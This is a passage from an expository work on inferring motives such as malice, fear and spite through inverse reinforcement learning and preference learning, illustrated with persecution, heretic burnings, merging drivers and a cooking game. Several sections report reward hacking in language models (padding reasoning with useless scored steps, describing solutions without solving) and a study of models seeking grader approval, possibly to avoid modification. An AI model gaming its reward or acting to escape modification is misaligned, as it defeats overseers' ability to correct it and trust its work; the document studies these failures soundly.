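Ordinary IRL assumes a single agent. Researchers would describe each frame by features such as whether Large is on the flower and where Small is. They would treat Small as part of the surroundings and record only how likely it is to move in each direction. From Large's behavior, the program would then infer a reward for states in which Small is blocked. It could not infer a reward for thwarting Small's goals, because its model of the maze gives Small no goals.

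We can see the difference by changing what Small wants. Suppose the clip shows Large keeping Small from the flower, and in the next maze Small wants the tree. A program that had learned to value "Small is kept from the flower" would guard the flower while Small reached the tree. A program that had learned to hinder Small would go to the tree to block it. If the learned feature were "Small cannot move", the program might even trap Small on the tree, where Small wants to be.

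"Small is blocked" implies less about Large's motives than "Large is hostile", since it fits a guard as well as an enemy. But the reward function still represents blocking as something Large values in itself. That would be wrong if Large blocked Small only to keep the flower for the next day, even though "Small is blocked" would still be accurate.

### What changes when the rival can plan

Multi-agent IRL gives each agent its own reward function. Each agent's best action then depends on what the others will do, so researchers have to assume how the agents anticipate one another. They usually assume a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent could do better by changing only its own plan.

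This assumption can affect which motive we infer. Suppose that a ruler and a minority each get 5 if both stay peaceful. If the ruler attacks a peaceful minority he gets 3, and if he stays peaceful while they attack he gets −10. If both attack he gets −2. The minority faces the same payoffs. Each side does best by matching what the other does, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both stay peaceful and one in which both attack. An observer who assumes that they are in the peaceful equilibrium will conclude from an attack that the ruler values the minority's harm at 2 or more. But if each side expects the other to attack, the ruler may attack without placing any value on the minority's harm.

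A Nash equilibrium also requires each side to be right about what the other will do. A ruler who attacks a peaceful minority because of an imaginary conspiracy is not in equilibrium with them, and a method that assumes equilibrium will attribute the attack to his rewards. Single-agent IRL has a similar problem with false beliefs, but multi-agent IRL requires agents to have accurate beliefs about each other's plans as well as about the rest of the world.

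### How much drivers care about one another

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used a method of this kind to predict how drivers would behave when one car merged in front of another. They gave each driver the utility

cos(φ) × (own reward) + sin(φ) × (other driver's reward),

where the angle φ measures how the driver weighs the two. An altruistic driver has an angle of 90° and cares only about the other. A prosocial driver, at 45°, weighs both equally. An egoistic driver has an angle of 0°, and a competitive one, at −45°, wants to do better than the other driver.

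The researchers first used IRL to learn drivers' basic rewards from recordings of traffic on US Highway 101. For each possible angle, they then calculated what the driver would do in a Nash equilibrium, and judged the angle by how closely this prediction matched the real car's path. They tested the method on 92 merges and compared it with a simple model in which each driver treats other cars as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

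| How the model treats other drivers | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| As egoistic players | 5% |
| As players with one fixed angle for each merge | 18% |
| As players whose angle can change during the merge | 25% |

Treating the other driver as someone who plans helped a little, and allowing drivers to care about each other helped more, though some of the improvement may have come from the model having an extra parameter to fit. The estimates of drivers' concern for others also changed within seconds. In one merge, a driver in the main lane looked egoistic, then prosocial while dropping back to let another car in, then egoistic again. The driver's concern for others probably didn't change that quickly, and he may have dropped back to avoid a collision.

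Merging drivers also looked more competitive than the others (P < 0.002). But a driver in a merging lane is running out of road, and unless the basic reward fully accounts for that, his urgency will look like a wish to beat the other driver. If the same people looked competitive when merging and prosocial when others merged in front of them, the angle would mainly measure their position on the road. Reeder's readers considered a person's circumstances when inferring his motive, and anyone interpreting these angles should too.

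In simulations, Schwarting and colleagues could estimate the angle well only while two cars were affecting each other. Before and after the merge, the estimate was uncertain and drifted away from the true value. Similarly, we can't learn much about how a ruler weighs a minority's interests from years in which his actions didn't affect that minority.

### Learning altruism from a cooking game

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used maximum entropy IRL to learn how much people in two cultural groups valued helping a stranger. The study recruited 300 Americans, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online game about making onion soup. Each participant's onions were close to the stove, while the other player, who was really a computer program, had to walk much further. Participants could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this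 took time they could have spent cooking.

In the first of three one-minute rounds, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so people within each group differed far more than the group averages did. About 78 per cent of the White participants were women, compared with 52 per cent of the Latino participants, which makes it harder to attribute the gap in sharing to culture.

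Oliveira and colleagues extracted 2,958 short records of what participants did after picking up an onion. In 476 of them, the participant gave it away. IRL then assigned reward weights to features of the game, such as who was holding an onion. On a scale where an onion in the participant's own pot counted as 1, an onion in the other player's hands had a weight of 0.08 in the program trained on White participants and 0.27 in the one trained on Latino participants. The second weight is more than three times the first, but Latino participants shared less than twice as much, so the weights don't directly measure how generous people were.

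The programs kept their relative generosity in six new kitchen layouts. The researchers also had them play a different game, in which they could give money to a poorer player. The researchers specified by hand that onions counted as a resource and that the programs should value money in the same way. The program trained on Latino participants donated more often. But no people played this second game, so we don't know whether the programs predicted how people would behave in it. The participants' pay also didn't depend on how much soup they made, and they might have shared less if it had.

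The learned weights may not be stable values even within the soup game. In the second round, participants switched to the disadvantaged kitchen, and the computer program helped half of them. Those it had helped shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while the others hardly changed. A weight learned from the first round would not predict this response. An observer could also easily mistake reciprocity for altruism in a society where people usually return favours.

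The most important point for inferring hostility is that this was single-agent IRL. The reward was for the other player having an onion, not for him being better off, though the two were nearly the same in this kitchen. If his stove had broken, a program with this reward might still have spent time giving him onions he could not use.

### Could the same method learn spite?

The mathematics of inverse reinforcement learning allows for a motive to harm someone as an end in itself. Schwarting and colleagues stopped at −45°, but their formula also works at −90°, where a driver ignores his own reward and wants only to make the other driver worse off. In the soup game, a program could learn a negative weight for the other player's onions.

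The obstacle is the data, because participants in the soup game could help or refuse to help but could not do harm. Someone who would have enjoyed ruining the other player's soup could do no more than keep his own onions, and someone who wanted to cook as much as possible could do the same. If participants could take onions from the other kitchen, a selfish player would take one only when that was quicker than fetching his own, and would then cook it, while a spiteful player might take one and throw it away.

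Even throwing it away would not prove spite if both scores were on the screen, since a competitive player could do it to stay ahead. We can distinguish spite from competitiveness partly by how much a player will give up to make a rival lose. Under the formula for drivers, someone with a negative angle will give up as much as |tan φ| units to make a rival lose one unit.

| Angle | Most he would give up to cost a rival 1 | If he could gain 1 or cost the rival 1 |
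|---|---|---|
| 0° (egoistic) | 0 | He takes the gain |
| −45° (competitive) | 1 | He is indifferent |
| −75° (mostly spiteful) | About 3.7 | He harms the rival |
| −90° (purely spiteful) | Any amount | He harms the rival |

Harming someone at little cost to oneself is poor evidence of spite, because a competitive person would do it too. Zizzo and Oswald's players paid at most 25 pence to destroy a pound of another player's money, and a competitive person would have paid up to a pound. To separate the two motives, an experimenter would have to charge players more than the victim loses, or let them choose between gaining a pound and destroying one.

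Someone who gives up a lot to harm a rival may still be acting out of fear or a wish to punish, so a clear case of spite would also need a harmless and innocent rival. A driver who closes a gap may be in a hurry. He would look more spiteful if he slowed down to hold up a car that was about to leave at the next exit, especially if he was late himself and had never met the other driver. Such cases are probably rare in traffic recordings. A program trained on ordinary merges would have to infer how spiteful a driver was from situations where competitive and spiteful drivers behave in much the same way.

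## How reward learning turns a means into an end

Inverse reinforcement learning works from what people do, but engineers can also ask people what they prefer. Chatbot developers usually show someone two answers and ask which is better, while researchers who train robots or game-playing programs may show two short recordings. A program then finds a reward function that would explain the choices, and the engineers train their system to earn as much of that reward as it can.

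*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how this procedure can mistake a means for an end. In its first example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it but eat them for her health. To please her, an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. Similarly, a ruler who chooses persecution over a quiet life may value persecution for its own sake or use it to achieve something else.

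### Two models of a choice

The standard method assumes that people judge a history by what it contains. If someone compares two histories, h and h′, the probability of choosing h is

P(h over h′) = σ(total reward in h − total reward in h′),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is softmax choice between two options.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, suggest that people also consider what a history leads to. In their model, the probability is

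P(h over h′) = σ([total reward in h + V(end of h)] − [total reward in h′ + V(end of h′)]),

where V is what the person expects to gain after the history ends. Someone comparing two unfinished games of chess may prefer the one in which a player captures the opponent's queen, even if only winning matters to them. There is some evidence that people do choose in this way. In a 2017 study by Paul Christiano and colleagues, the learned reward functions gave reward for events that people expected to pay off later.

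Marklund and colleagues work out what happens if people choose in the second way but the program assumes the first. In the simplest case, a person compares single steps from the same starting state, and there are enough different comparisons to link all the states together. The starting state contributes the same reward to both histories, so it cancels. The person's choices then depend only on the values of the two states where the steps end. The program's formula has no V, so it can reproduce those choices only if

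r̂(s) = V(s) + a constant,

where r̂ is the learned reward function. The constant doesn't affect any choice, so the program has in effect learned the value function and mistaken it for the reward function. More comparisons of this kind won't correct the mistake, because the result describes what the program learns from unlimited data.

The proof works for any V, including one based on false beliefs. If a ruler expects great benefits from expelling a minority because he thinks they poison wells, the program will infer that he values their absence for its own sake.

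With longer histories, the program learns some mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation. Apart from a change of scale and an added constant, a conflated reward function has the form

r̂ = (1 − β) × r + β × V,

where r is the true reward function and β, the degree of conflation, is more than 0 and at most 1. If β is 1, the program has learned only the value function. They expect that real learned reward functions will seldom fit this formula exactly, though anticipated rewards probably influence them heavily.

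### Ordinary life, persecution and security

A small amount of conflation can do great damage, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state example. In the ordinary state, which has a reward of 0, an agent can stay or try to leave, but trying succeeds only with a small probability, ε. If the agent succeeds, it reaches a second state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to a goal state with a large reward, M, from which it returns to the ordinary state.

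Their paper doesn't discuss persecution, but we can illustrate the problem by relabeling the states as ordinary life, persecution and lasting security. Let each step last a month, M be 20 and ε be 0.01. Persecution gives the ruler no satisfaction and lowers his reward by 1 for every month it continues. We count the whole benefit of security, 20, in the month he achieves it.

A ruler who persecutes whenever he can, and then moves on at once, repeats a cycle that averages 100 months of ordinary life, one month of persecution and one month at the goal. He loses 1 in the month of persecution and gains 20 in the month at the goal, so he nets 19 every 102 months, or about 0.19 a month. This is the best he can do, since he would average 0 if he never persecuted and −1 if he never stopped.

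Now suppose a system acts for him with a reward function that is correct except that persecution earns 1 instead of −1. If the system moves on to security, it earns 20 once but then has to wait about 100 months for another chance to persecute. It therefore earns 1 + 20 = 21 every 102 months, or about 0.21 a month. If it continues the persecution, it earns 1 a month, so it never moves on to security.

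Even a much smaller reward would keep the system there. If persecution earns x a month, staying and moving on are equally good when

x = (x + 20)/102,

which gives x ≈ 0.198. Any reward above this, or about 1 per cent of the reward for security, makes the system persecute for ever. By the ruler's own standards, that is the worst possible result.

The value function gives persecution far more than this.

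| State | True reward | Value compared with ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | 0 | 0 |
| Persecution | −1 | 18.6 |
| Lasting security | 20 | 19.8 |

Persecution has nearly as high a value as security because security can follow it immediately. A program that learned from single-step comparisons would use the values in the last column as rewards. Even a program that used a mixture of about 6 per cent value and 94 per cent true reward would get trapped in persecution. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation between value and reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and the chance of leaving ordinary life is small enough.

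### Why this differs from potential shaping

Marklund and colleagues reject the hypothesis that the mistake is harmless. The hypothesis draws on potential shaping, which also rewards useful steps but leaves the best policy unchanged. If the mistake worked the same way, a system that got some reward for persecution would persecute only as long as the ruler would have, and then move on to security.

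Potential shaping rewards progress only once, because an agent loses a state's potential when it leaves that state. Suppose we use the values in the table as potentials, without discounting. The system gains an extra 18.6 when it goes from ordinary life to persecution. If it stays another month, it gains 18.6 and loses 18.6, which leaves only the true penalty of 1. A conflated reward function that used the same values would add 18.6 every month without subtracting it.

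According to *Length Value Model* (2026), even potential shaping is safe only if the potential stays fixed during training and the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the rewards.

A program could safely treat an act's advantage as the reward instead. The advantage is the act's expected total reward minus that of the best act available. In persecution, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has one of about −1.2, so a system that maximized advantage would move on. According to Marklund and colleagues, Bradley Knox and others showed in 2024 that using the exact advantages preserves the best policies, but agents did poorly when a program had learned only approximate advantages.

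### Systems that got stuck

The same thing happened in a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent played the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key that would complete the level. Marklund and colleagues report that it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Completing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more reward.

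Language models can get stuck as well. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct answers and adding a score for each reasoning step. The model began to write many short, useless steps, and it solved fewer problems than one trained only on correct answers. In one solution, lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers" each scored nearly 1, and the total reached about 146. The researchers reduced the problem by rewarding only the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so repeating a step with the same score added no reward.

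In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a model with the sum of its step scores taught it to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it. They largely avoided this by judging each solution by its worst step. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving and meaningless repetition among the failures researchers commonly report.

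These step scores measure whether a step is correct, not what someone expects to gain from it, so they don't confirm that human choices produce conflation. But they show how a system can exploit a reward for a useful step when it can collect that reward repeatedly.

### Does persecution meet the conditions?

According to Marklund and colleagues, conflation is dangerous when high-reward states are hard to visit often and other states have a high value and are easy to revisit, but give much less reward than average. They prove their result only for the three-state example and leave a more general theorem to future work.

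Some kinds of persecution are hard to repeat. After Edward I expelled the Jews, a system that got a reward for each expulsion would have had nobody left to expel. It might have invited them back to expel them again. A court that looks for secret heretics can continue much longer because it can always find new suspects, especially if it trusts confessions obtained by torture.

Persecution must also give the persecutor less reward than he gets on average. This is plausible for a ruler who loses taxes and soldiers in the hope of becoming safe, but less so for one who profits immediately by confiscating property.

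Whether the goal is hard to visit often depends on what the ruler wants. If he wants land, he can enjoy it every month after he gets it. Suppose security gave a reward of 20 every month that the ruler stayed secure. A system with a conflated reward function would then leave persecution for security and stay there, because security would have the higher reward. Safety from a hidden enemy is harder to reach, and a ruler who believes in a conspiracy may never be sure that he has defeated it. Religious unity can be just as hard to achieve if the authorities doubt that converts are sincere.

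The danger is therefore greatest when fear or piety leads to a long search for hidden enemies. It is smaller when greed leads to a single expulsion, though the program could still wrongly expel a minority with no land.

### Explaining away real malice

A program that allows for consequences can make the opposite mistake and attribute a malicious ruler's choices to some later benefit that he did not care about. Suppose another ruler values each month of persecution at 1 and security at 0. He would choose persecution over ordinary life practically every time, as would the ruler who wants security. Given only this choice, a program couldn't distinguish them, and if it assumed ordinary motives, it would infer that both wanted security. To tell them apart, it would need data on a choice between continuing a persecution and moving on to security. The malicious ruler would almost always continue,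 while the other would move on about 77 per cent of the time.

Which mistake is worse depends on how people use the program. If it acts for the ruler, mistaking persecution for an end may make it persecute forever, while mistaking malice for a desire for security would make it pursue security. But if a neighbouring state uses the program to decide how to protect the minority, overlooking malice is more dangerous, because guaranteeing the ruler's borders would not stop him.

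### Asking better questions

Marklund and Van Roy propose that programs learn r and V separately, using the choice model that includes expected consequences. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through an outer wall and come out on the other side. The two people made different choices, but the program recovered the same reward function from both. It took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

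The program learned faster from comparisons between histories that ended in the same state, because the person's expectations about the future then cancel out. Such a comparison would also distinguish the two rulers. Suppose two histories both end with security. One contains two months of ordinary life followed by one of persecution, and the other contains one month of ordinary life followed by two of persecution. The ruler who wants security would choose the shorter persecution about 73 per cent of the time, and the malicious ruler would choose the longer one just as often. Five independent choices of the longer persecution would favour malice by about 148 to 1. Even the standard choice model would give the correct interpretation of these choices, so the selection of comparisons can matter as much as the model.

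The method has limits. The simulated people followed the choice formula exactly, which real people won't do. Marklund and Van Roy also assume that a person can judge from a history whether their goals are being met, but someone who cares about a heretic's soul can't tell from any history whether God has saved it.

Some newer methods account for people's expectations without trying to separate ends from means. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by where they expect it to lead and what else the writer could have done. Their method therefore models preferences as regret, the gap between an act's expected result and the best available one. On one benchmark, a model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for one trained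 with a widely used method.

This is good evidence that the method produces better answers, but it doesn't show what people value for its own sake. Regret stays the same when potential shaping changes the reward function, so the method leaves that question open by design. Marklund and Van Roy also warn that a program that infers rewards from regret has to assume that people's beliefs are correct, which can make a mistaken fear look like malice.

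Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains reward models so that their scores partway through an answer predict the final score. Given only the first half of each of two answers, his largest model identified the better one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a standard reward model. He notes that these scores measure the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality". A system can safely use them to predict how an answer will turn out, provided that it doesn't count each prediction as a reward.

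### Varying the circumstances

Data from several environments can also help, because a means loses its appeal when it no longer leads to the goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a way to choose environments and kinds of feedback that reveal the most about a reward function. The feedback includes demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to switch a robot off.

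But varied data may not be enough if the program keeps the standard choice model. Suppose half the ruler's comparisons between persecution and ordinary life come from a world where persecution never brings security. He would choose persecution almost every time in the original world and about 27 per cent of the time in the new one, or 63 per cent overall. To fit that rate, the standard model would assign persecution about 0.55 more reward than ordinary life. A system with that reward function would still persecute for ever in the original world.

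When the agent is an AI model, researchers can change its beliefs instead of its environment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) distinguishes models that follow their developers' intentions from models that seek high scores. If a model believes that its developers and its grader want different things, its behaviour shows which it follows. But the test doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval so that nobody will modify it. Researchers would need a case where approval no longer protected the model from modification to tell those two apart.

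People's beliefs also change without any experiment. Augustine came to support coercion after his colleagues persuaded him that it worked. A program that assumed he followed one policy throughout could not easily account for his choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for modelling human error assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer rewards from people who are still learning.

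### Correcting mistakes and asking for reasons

Developers can also look for mistakes in a reward function by watching what a system trained on it does. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a system on a faulty reward function. They collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a safer reference system, use them mainly to lower rewards that were too high, and repeat the process. Their method matched or outperformed every alternative they tried, within the number of comparisons they allowed, in simulations of pandemic policy, diabetes treatment, traffic and a simple gardening task. They generated the preferences from the true reward function, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with real people.

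The ruler's preference depends on how long the histories are. If he saw ten months of persecution beside ten months of ordinary life, he would prefer the persecution, because he would expect security to follow. He would lose 10 units of reward during the persecution, but the state it ends in has a value of 18.6. He would prefer ordinary life only if the histories lasted 19 months or more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask for preferences between complete histories, partly to avoid this kind of problem.

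It may be easier to ask people for their reasons. If a ruler honestly said that he would stop persecuting the minority as soon as he was safe, that would answer the question directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how programs that evaluate answers can be trained by comparing their written criticisms with people's. When the training rewarded a program for covering the points people had made, it learned to write too many criticisms. With a different reward, it eventually began to repeat the same criticism. People's explanations can be unreliable too. In Crockett's experiment, the men who punished unfair players in secret did not report their retributive motives accurately. Stated reasons are therefore more convincing when they agree with choices between histories that end the same way.

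None of these methods is likely to separate ends from means perfectly, so the system's capability also matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers give it an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under those conditions, and limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount can produce good results.

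In the three-state example, a system that chose at random between staying and moving would spend about 200 months in ordinary life for every two months of persecution and one of security. The ruler would get a reward of about 0.09 a month, which is less than the 0.19 he could have had but much better than the −1 he would get from a capable system with a slightly mistaken reward function.

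## Learning values from historical records

Asking someone to compare histories that end in the same way can show whether they want a thing as a means or as an end, but the person has to be alive to answer. A program learning about the people of a medieval town has only the records that someone wrote and kept. These show some of what the townspeople did, but usually not what they believed or what else they could have done.

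### When the persecutors were wrong about the world

Suppose a town believes that heresy brings plague, and it burns a heretic. The burning does the town 2 units of harm through lost trade and unrest. The townspeople think that sparing him would raise the chance of plague by ten percentage points, and a plague would do 100 units of harm. So they expect the burning to prevent 10 units of harm, for a net gain of 8. In fact the heretic has no effect on the plague, so the town loses 2.

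A program that assumes the townspeople knew this finds no benefit in the burning. Under softmax choice with β = 1, people with no wish to harm the heretic would burn him despite that loss about 12 per cent of the time, while people who valued his death at 10 would do so almost every time. The program therefore treats the burning as evidence of a wish to harm. The table compares it with a second program that allows for the false belief and starts with a 10 per cent chance of hostility, a 30 per cent chance of fear based on the false belief, and a 60 per cent chance of neither.

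| Conclusion | Before | After one burning | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility, if the program assumes true beliefs | 14% | 58% | 92% |
| Hostility, if it allows for the false belief | 10% | 21% | 24% |
| Fear, if it allows for the false belief | 30% | 64% | 73% |

Given more records of burnings, the first program would assign near-certain probability to a motive the townspeople may not have had. The second program's odds for fear would never rise much above the initial three to one, because frightened and hostile towns burn heretics equally often.

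In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that infers beliefs and preferences together. In one of their examples, someone takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If he thought the noodle shop was open, he probably wanted noodles. If he knew it was closed, we can't tell from his route whether he likes them, and he may have been avoiding a doughnut shop that would have tempted him. When 40 people explained the route in their own words, they favoured explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation, as the program did.

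Their program also allows for people who make plans and then abandon them. In another example, someone eats doughnuts twice and goes to the vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to avoid temptation. Because of that detour, the program gives a 59 per cent chance that he prefers the café, and 54 per cent of the 50 people asked agreed. Similarly, a town might resolve every spring to leave heretics alone but burn one whenever plague came near, so counting the burnings would overstate how much the townspeople wanted them.

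Evans and colleagues found that a few actions often fit several combinations of belief and preference. Telling fear from hatred in the town would therefore require independent evidence of what people believed.

### Options that nobody had

A program also has to know what people could have done instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

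Suppose the program assumes that the town could have exiled the heretic without any drawback, and that the townspeople would have felt just as safe. A frightened town would then have burned him only about 12 per cent of the time, so the burning favours hostility over fear by about 8 to 1. But if no neighbouring town would take him, exile was impossible, and the burning doesn't distinguish the two motives.

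In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that such mistakes usually did no harm, since the robot would have behaved the same way anyway. The worst results came when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best option. In extreme cases the robot concluded the opposite of the truth. They also prove that the harm averages out to zero if the person would have made the same choice from either list of options, and if the robot is equally likely to have the longer or the shorter list. Historical records probably don't meet the second condition. We now know of remedies for plague that a medieval council had never heard of, though a council may also have discussed options that nobody wrote down.

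### Who wrote the documents and who kept them

Suppose that fear motivated 50 of 100 burnings and hatred motivated the other 50. Officials keep 80 per cent of the files on burnings motivated by fear, because those files make them look responsible, and 20 per cent of the files on burnings motivated by hatred. Forty files about fear and ten about hatred survive, so a program that reads them all will estimate that fear motivated 80 per cent of the burnings. The estimate would be the same for a million burnings if officials kept files at the same rates. If the victims' families had kept the files instead, the program might overestimate hatred.

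Compiling modern collections of historical records introduces further selection. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, reports a warning from a researcher named Ahmad that models trained on old texts reflect which archives survived, which were digitised and which languages dominate. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four language models from separate organisations misrepresented minority scripts in the same way, and traced the problem to who had been able to write about whom. A better program can't correct this, because the descriptions it would need are missing from everyone's data.

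Historians can correct some mistakes a program makes when reading surviving documents. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, used names to guess the sex of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920. The guesses were 81 per cent accurate but understated the gap between men's and women's incomes, giving 0.713 on a logarithmic scale instead of 0.822. The researchers then used the true sex of a random tenth of the taxpayers to measure and adjust for the program's errors, which raised the estimate to 0.814.

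The same method could check a program that labels accusations or punishments. Motives are harder to check, because the method needs correct labels for the random sample. Browning and Goldhagen read the same interrogations and would have labelled the motives differently. Adjusting a program to match either historian would reproduce that historian's view. It also wouldn't correct for the files that officials threw away.

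### Learning from nine centuries of text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the largest attempt to use old writings to teach AI systems how values change. They want AI to learn this because they worry that systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, as systems built in an earlier century might have entrenched slavery.

Researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train two language models for each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of their time. Another AI system learns from each century's model in turn. Its three tasks are to keep up with changing values, to predict later ones, and to influence people without holding back their moral progress. The researchers measure values with 5,104 questions and reduce the answers to 19 scores covering moral choices, values and worldviews.

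Retraining on each century's preferences often worked about as well as trying to predict the next century's. Projecting the latest change forward in a straight line did worse than the best of the other methods. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and acknowledge that their texts have little cultural diversity and that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. More than 99 per cent of the documents are in English, and every model began as a modern one, so even the thirteenth-century model had already learned from modern texts.

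A change in moral judgements can also come from a change in beliefs. If people stop approving of burnings, they may have stopped wanting heretics to suffer or stopped thinking that heresy brings plague. A system that learned only the trend could not tell which. If it learned from conduct instead, it might mistake the effects of stronger government for greater kindness. Attacks on Jews, for example, became rarer in early modern Europe with little sign that people disliked Jews less.

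### Models that have read only old books

Other researchers train models from scratch on texts written before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It learned from 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models with a cutoff of 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a classical Chinese model. Göttlich and colleagues built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

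The main reason to train a model from scratch is that a modern model retains knowledge of later events. Telling it to write as someone from the past doesn't solve the problem, according to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025). Later information can leak into the training data even with a strict cutoff. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly named who was US president in 1936.

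Such models could help a program account for false beliefs. One trained on the writings of people who thought heresy brought plague might show what they expected a burning to achieve, so the program would not assume they knew that heresy didn't cause plague. But TypewriterLM's texts begin in 1700 and come mostly from the nineteenth century, so it would be little help with the Black Death. It also reflects the selection bias in its sources, since books from Harvard's library make up nearly 98 per cent of its training text and court proceedings 0.07 per cent.

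Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that talking to a model like this does not establish what people of the period believed. It can still change what people today think of them. In their experiment, 121 people predicted and discussed Talkie's moral judgements, and their average rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty then fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. Among those who used a modern model, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. If a period model gave a misleading picture of why people persecuted others, its users might come to believe it.

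### Can language models recognise motives in old sources?

Nobody appears to have published a test of how well language models attribute motives in historical sources. The closest study, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), used a modern story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is defrauding an insurer. When the doctor reported the fraud, every model tested rated him as less intent on harming the colleague than human readers did.

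The difference was clearer when a model could answer freely. In a similar story about an insurance employee, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues. The model Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1 per cent of its answers. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, that figure rose to between 55 and 93 per cent.

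They also examined the model's internal activity to see whether it was detecting malice but leaving it out of its ratings. They found no sign of this, because the internal signal for malice was also weak. For duty and concern for others, the ratings were higher than the internal signals.

If this pattern holds for old documents, a language model would miss malice whenever a chronicler gave a pious reason for a burning and left out the grudge behind it. But reporting fraud is a good deed, and models may judge someone who burns people differently. The characters are also fictional, so the study can't show whether the models or the human readers were right.

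Tests of historical skill offer further warnings. *Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving examination in history. The best scored 96.6 per cent, while the average student scored 44.1. Yet on one question about the order of some sources, six of the eight models relied on what the sources described and overlooked the circumstances in which they were written. A model that read a charge of well-poisoning this way would treat the poisoning as fact. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026), a test based on China's imperial examinations, left out highly contested questions because they had no stable marking criteria. Questions about persecutors' motives would often be excluded for the same reason.

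### Preferences that would not count

Whether a program infers malice or fear matters more if a machine then acts on people's preferences. In "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", a chapter in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian should try to satisfy people's preferences, except hostile ones such as malice, envy and sadism. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another.

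In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell considers how machines that serve many people could treat a preference for others' suffering. He treats Alice's overall utility as her own well-being plus some multiple of Bob's. If the multiple is negative, Alice benefits from Bob's suffering, and the machine could set the multiple to zero. He finds envy and pride harder to exclude because so much of people's self-esteem depends on comparing themselves with others.

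Suppose a hundred townspeople would each gain 1 unit from a heretic's death, and he would lose 50. A machine that added up everyone's preferences would burn him. If the townspeople are malicious, Harsanyi's rule of excluding hostile preferences saves him by removing their 100 units. If they instead fear that his heresy will bring plague, the rule doesn't apply, because wanting to avoid plague isn't hostile. Whether the machine spares him then depends on whether its model of the world also links heresy to plague.

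| Real motive | Inferred motive | If the machine knows heresy is harmless | If it accepts the town's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Fear | Spares him and works against plague | Burns him |
| Fear | Malice | Spares him but gives the fear no weight | Spares him but gives the fear no weight |
| Malice | Fear | Spares him and works against plague | Burns him |
| Malice | Malice | Spares him | Spares him |

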